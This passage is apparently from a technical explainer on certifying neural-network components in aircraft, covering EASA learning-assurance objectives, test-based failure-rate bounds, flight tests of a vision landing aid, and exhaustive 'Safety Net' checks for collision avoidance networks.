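Even with identical weights, a network can give different results, because computers round after each operation and the order of addition affects the rounding. In arithmetic with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total becomes 101. Parallel processors and mathematical libraries add numbers in different orders, and a network performs millions of additions.

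A model's semantics is the function it computes, whatever the format or code. Exact preservation means that the trained and converted models give the same output for every input. Where rounding makes that impractical, engineers can set a tolerance τ and require that

|f_aircraft(x) − f_trained(x)| ≤ τ for every input x in the ODD.

The tolerance has to be based on what the system needs. In the warning example, the two outputs differ by 0.78, so a tolerance of 1 would have allowed the false warning. For the landing aid, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the height estimate is especially sensitive to the apparent angle between the runway's sides when the aircraft is high and far away, so a small change in the network's output that is harmless close to the runway can matter at 2 nautical miles.

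EASA requires applicants to record each conversion step and the tools used, and to confirm that the model's behaviour stays within tolerance. An optimisation that changes the behaviour goes back to the training stage, and the model has to pass the middle peak again. Whether this happens depends more on the measured effect on the output than on the name of the technique. EASA names pruning (removing weights) and quantisation (storing them less precisely) as optimisations that may change the behaviour, but it also lists the choice of fixed-point arithmetic, which is closely related to quantisation, among those allowed during implementation.

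### Verifying the inference model

The applicant now repeats the test-set evaluation and the stability and robustness tests on the inference model. Comparing overall scores is a weak check of whether conversion has preserved the model's behaviour, because conversion can correct some errors and introduce as many new ones. Comparing the two models' outputs image by image reveals such changes, but only for the images tested. EASA expects applicants will need specific methods, such as formal proof, to show that the model has kept its properties.

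Requirements-based tests follow in at least two settings, first with the constituent running on its target computer and then with it connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the real sensors. Failures in these tests may be unrelated to the weights. For example, a correct answer can arrive too late, or a camera can deliver darker images than the one used for training.

Applicants can rely less on the training computers by doing the complete verification on the aircraft's hardware. EASA then waives the separate analysis of differences between the two platforms. Daedalean planned to work this way, but the FAA project was not a demanding test of the plan. The prototype ran on a commercial graphics processor, similar to the training hardware, with flight software that was not meant to meet DO-178C. The team translated the networks into another format without pruning or quantising them.

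### Closing the data and the requirements

Before the W-shaped process ends, the applicant reviews the verification work to confirm that the test procedures and their results were correct, that the team justified every discrepancy and that the three data sets met their requirements. EASA also wants the applicant to reassess the ODD, since testing may have revealed a condition that nobody had listed.

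The performance evaluation must cover all pairs of ODD parameters, such as every distance range with every sun position. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with almost ten million full combinations. Testing every pair can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

Finally, engineers use conventional methods to verify that the constituent meets its requirements in the fully integrated system. The data sets and the tools that transformed them stay under configuration control, like the code, so that investigators or later developers can reconstruct the model.

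### What the FAA study tested in flight

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean and the FAA flew the landing aid in a Cessna 182 in Florida. They made eighteen approaches on two flights, some to runways that were in the training data and some to runways that weren't. The component for recognising unfamiliar inputs was unfinished and switched off.

On the first approach, to a familiar runway, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the way. At the first unfamiliar runway, the system worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was high, and it gave no guidance. During sharp turns it briefly lost the runway, because the prototype's computer could run the detection network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, it mistook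 a river with two bridges for a runway.

The second flight took place around sunset. The system worked despite glare on another unfamiliar runway, although its distance and height estimates were slightly low because the database gave the wrong runway width. Learning assurance for the network would not have prevented that error. As the light faded, guidance began later, and on the final landing, well outside the ODD, it did not begin at all. The FAA's pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

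Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process produced evidence of generalisation, and explanations and remedies for the shortcomings they saw, even though the system was still in design. For each group of DO-178C objectives, they also list any records that learning assurance adds, such as test-set results alongside the software test results. One aim was to find out whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification rules. The report's stated outcomes do not include a finding that it does, and the report is not FAA policy. Because the project had no test set or production hardware, it could show that developers can follow most of the steps, but not that a finished case would pass.

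The FAA has since sponsored work on a similar function at the highest assurance level. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses Overarching Properties, an approach that bases the assurance argument on a few general properties of a product instead of a fixed list of process objectives.

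## Judging whether the evidence is enough

At the end of the W-shaped process, the applicant has error rates, training curves and test records. The safety assessment needs an estimate of how often the constituent will fail in service, which these records do not give directly.

### Turning a failure rate into a requirement on the model

When a system contains machine learning and its safety assessment is quantitative, EASA requires the applicant to turn the model's measured performance into a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. Engineers who follow DO-178C, by contrast, never estimate a failure probability for their software. EASA admits that relating measured performance to failure rates is challenging and needs further investigation.

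A frozen network is deterministic, so the randomness in its failure probability comes from its inputs, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. If a network fails on certain images, its failure probability is the probability of receiving one of them. A conventional program with a bug has a failure probability in the same sense, but programmers normally correct the bugs they find, whereas developers of a network accept from the start that it will get some proportion of inputs wrong.

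Pai's example is a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. A missed warning would be a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The requirement on the network follows in four steps:

1. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine, allots missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight.
2. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the limit becomes 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
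3. The network examines 12 images in the time available. Conventional software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more.
4. If each miss has probability p and is independent of the others, the system fails with probability Σ C(12,k) pᵏ(1−p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12. This stays within the limit up to p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

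If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten (p = 0.1), the formula gives one missed sign in about 20,000. Such a network can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

This result depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next. If low sun hid the sign in one image, it would probably hide it in the next eleven too. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all twelve images or none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirement, and wants developers to verify the finished component on realistic sequences. He also calls the requirements too optimistic because they leave out false detections.

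### What Objective LM-04 requires

A model usually makes more errors in service than on its training data. The difference is the generalisation gap, G = |E_out − E_in|, where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation. In Objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for a quantified bound on this gap, in the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant allows for, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample of data makes the bound wrong. The applicant adds a corresponding margin to the performance requirements and later checks the bound on the test set. If the margin is unacceptably large, EASA suggests constraining the learning further or changing the system's architecture.

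One way to obtain a bound is from the complexity of the model. EASA gives this formula for N training examples:

G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that models of the chosen type can label in every possible way. Suppose a classifier has nine million weights, as many as the landing aid's four networks have together, and d equals the number of weights. With 900 million training images, the formula still allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point would take about a trillion images, but the landing project had fewer than a million.

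The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model that training could have produced, including one that memorised its training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Until tighter bounds exist, it points applicants to bounds based on testing, which need a large test set.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

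A test-based bound applies to one finished model, so the number of weights drops out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the following holds with confidence of at least 1 − δ after n independent tests:

E_out ≤ E_test + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.39 percentage points. A model with a 1% error rate on the test set would then have an error rate of at most 1.39% in operation, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for general performance but not for rare failures, since 0.39% is about one failure in 260.

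If a model passes all n independent tests, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with a true failure rate of p would pass them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops to 5% when pn is about 3.

| Failure rate to show, per test | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Tests needed for a Hoeffding margin of this size |
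|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 150 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 quintillion |

For the sign detector, Pai uses a stricter, two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality and calculates that a gap of 1.2 percentage points requires 26,393 independent samples. Those samples would support the requirement on individual images. To show directly that the whole component misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign, with no misses.

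### Why images are not tests, and tests are not flight hours

All these figures apply only to independent tests drawn from actual operating conditions. Successive video frames are too alike to count as independent, so a second frame adds little evidence to the first.

Suppose the landing aid's developers tested it on 100,000 images, 500 from each of 200 approaches. If they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average error of each approach, instead of treating every image as independent, the margin grows from 0.39 to 8.7 percentage points. Even that margin may be too small, because approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon are also similar.

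The error rate per image must also be converted into a rate per flight hour. At six images a second, the landing aid processes 21,600 images an hour. One error per 100,000 images would mean an error every 4.6 hours of use, far more often than one failure per 100,000 hours. A filter can remove isolated errors, so the failure rate may be much lower than the error rate. But errors that come in runs get through the filter, so the failure rate may also be much higher than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests. EASA therefore wants applicants to analyse how the post-processing changes the failure probabilities.

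The bounds also describe an average over all inputs. If a model fails in 10% of landings towards a low sun and never otherwise, and such landings make up 1% of the total, its average failure rate is 0.1%. A pilot landing towards a low sun still faces a 10% risk of model failure. EASA asks applicants to look for parts of the ODD where large errors cluster and address them by changing the architecture, limiting the system's use or adding other protection.

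### Evidence of robustness

EASA wants applicants to test the model's stability under small disturbances across the whole ODD. For robustness, they test "adversarial" inputs designed to make the model fail, inputs unlike the training data, and unusual conditions within the ODD, such as snow or fog.

Formal methods can go further than tests by proving that no disturbance up to a certain size changes the output for a given input. In the warning function from earlier, with h = 10 and d = 12, the correct network computes y = d − h = 2 and gives a warning. If each input may be off by up to 0.5, y cannot fall below 1, so the network still gives the warning. The faulty network, y = d − 1.5h, gives −3 at the same point and cannot rise above −1.75 under the same disturbances. Its output is therefore also provably stable, even though it wrongly gives no warning.

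Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and EASA notes that current methods appear limited to such local evaluations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation required by Reluplex, an early proof tool for neural networks, grows exponentially with network size. It also cites a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

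### What the MLEAP project found

EASA expected answers to several of these questions from MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Its final report came out in May 2024, two months after Issue 02 of the concept paper, so Issue 02 could only refer to future refinements.

*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes three use cases. The first system transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of getting no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and foreign accents. The second helps inspectors find dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third uses a neural network in place of the tables in a collision avoidance system for drones. The first two targets are far looser than any failure rate for aircraft systems, so a person or another system would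 have to catch the remaining errors.

The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect the assessment of data completeness and representativeness. The researchers tried methods on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally the aviation cases. Few methods failed outright, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors, and the attempts on speech data gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and conclude that experts have to interpret it. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. An applicant can use these methods to find gaps, but cannot cite a score from one of them as proof that a data set is complete.

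The consortium reviewed the available bounds on generalisation and found that some measures based on the size of a model's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a better score can go with worse performance on new data. It also listed common mistakes, such as unsuitable ways of splitting the data. For robustness, it covered noisy and corrupted inputs as well as edge and corner cases, and distinguished disturbances at several levels, from single pixels to whole scenarios. A model may tolerate pixel noise and still fail when an unfamiliar object appears. The report gives the consortium's opinion and does not commit EASA to accepting any method.

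### The objection that a process proves nothing about the model

An applicant could complete every step of the W-shaped process and still have an unsafe model. Christensen and colleagues argue that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space, and they cite earlier research that found the W-shaped process insufficient on its own. The numbers above support their argument. Testing cannot realistically demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion, and few projects could collect enough independent cases to demonstrate even one in 100,000.

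The same objection applies to DO-178C, which also infers safety from the software's development process, though reviewers can at least trace that software to its requirements. EASA claims only "adequate confidence" for learning assurance, and it adds protection that works once the model is in service.

**Monitoring.** EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and that its outputs and their confidence stay within set limits. The crew needs procedures for responding to a monitor's alerts. Checking a speed or an altitude is simple, but checking an image is much harder, as EASA concedes, because an image can have normal brightness and contrast and still show something absent from the model's training data. EASA suggests using a discriminator to detect unfamiliar inputs, but if the discriminator is itself a trained model, it would need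 evidence of its own. Confidence estimates can also mislead, as the landing aid's did on unfamiliar runways.

Applicants must define the measures, thresholds and review periods they will use to check in service that their design assumptions still hold. They must also record data in enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around a deviation and to show trends, such as a gradual change in operating conditions. For accident investigations, airborne systems also need crash-resistant memory. Recording can reveal a problem that testing missed, but only after aircraft have been exposed to it. Confirming a low failure rate this way is also slow. A hundred aircraft that each used a system for 1,000 hours a year would need three years without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours.

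A conventional monitor or backup outside the model can limit the harm when the model is wrong. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a separate sensor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000. But if half of the network's misses happen in fog, where the sensor can't detect obstacles either, both miss about one in 2,000, or fifty times as many. EASA therefore tells applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

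Outside protection answers the objection best of the three, because it works even if nobody understands the network. But engineers can use it only where they can build a check that is simpler than the task. A system can compare a suggested radio frequency with a list of valid ones, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a camera image contains a runway.

### Safety Nets: checking every possible input

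For some functions, developers can avoid statistics altogether. Christensen and colleagues, who did most of their work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), studied two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems. One advises pilots to turn, and the other advises them to climb or descend. Each starts from a table that gives the best advice at every point on a grid of variables such as distance, bearing and time to closest approach. The table is the specification, so developers know the correct answer for every entry.

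The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables. They then ran the networks on every grid point and, wherever the advice was wrong, stored the point and the right answer in a table of exceptions. In use, the system checks the exceptions first and consults the network only if it finds nothing there. This combination, called a Safety Net, matches the original table at every grid point however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a longer list of exceptions.

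| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table for the full collision avoidance system, ACAS X, would need. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than that table, and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But the 4 GiB table covers far more situations than the two simplified systems do. Storing only the advice for the same grid points, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. The researchers estimate that a more compact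 format would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the 35 MiB table. They caution that a Safety Net for the full system would be considerably larger than theirs.

The case for certification is stronger than the case for saving memory. Because the researchers checked every grid point, the generalisation gap on the grid is zero, and they argue that this meets LM-04 and the objectives for requirements-based testing. They did not need separate training and test sets because the networks only had to memorise a known table. Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a bound set in advance and a check afterwards, and they expect the exhaustive check to satisfy the second part. An applicant would still have to build the list of exceptions from the network as it runs on the aircraft's computer, because rounding there could create errors missing from the list.

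The guarantee holds only at grid points. Real aircraft are rarely at an exact grid point, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. Bearings on the horizontal grid are 9° apart, and the largest distance values are 8,000 feet apart. The original systems interpolate between grid points, and an earlier version of Safety Nets proved agreement over continuous regions. Christensen and colleagues leave extending the guarantee beyond grid points to future work.

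The method does not work for camera images. Even in black and white with 256 shades of grey, the landing aid's 128-by-128-pixel crop has about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶ possible versions, too many for anyone to check. There is also no table of correct answers, because people have to label each image. Rounding to the nearest known example would not help, because an image with an obstacle on the runway can differ by only a few pixels from one without. Developers could build a grid of distances, angles and sun positions, but each point on it would stand for countless different images, and a correct answer for one would not guarantee correct answers for the others.
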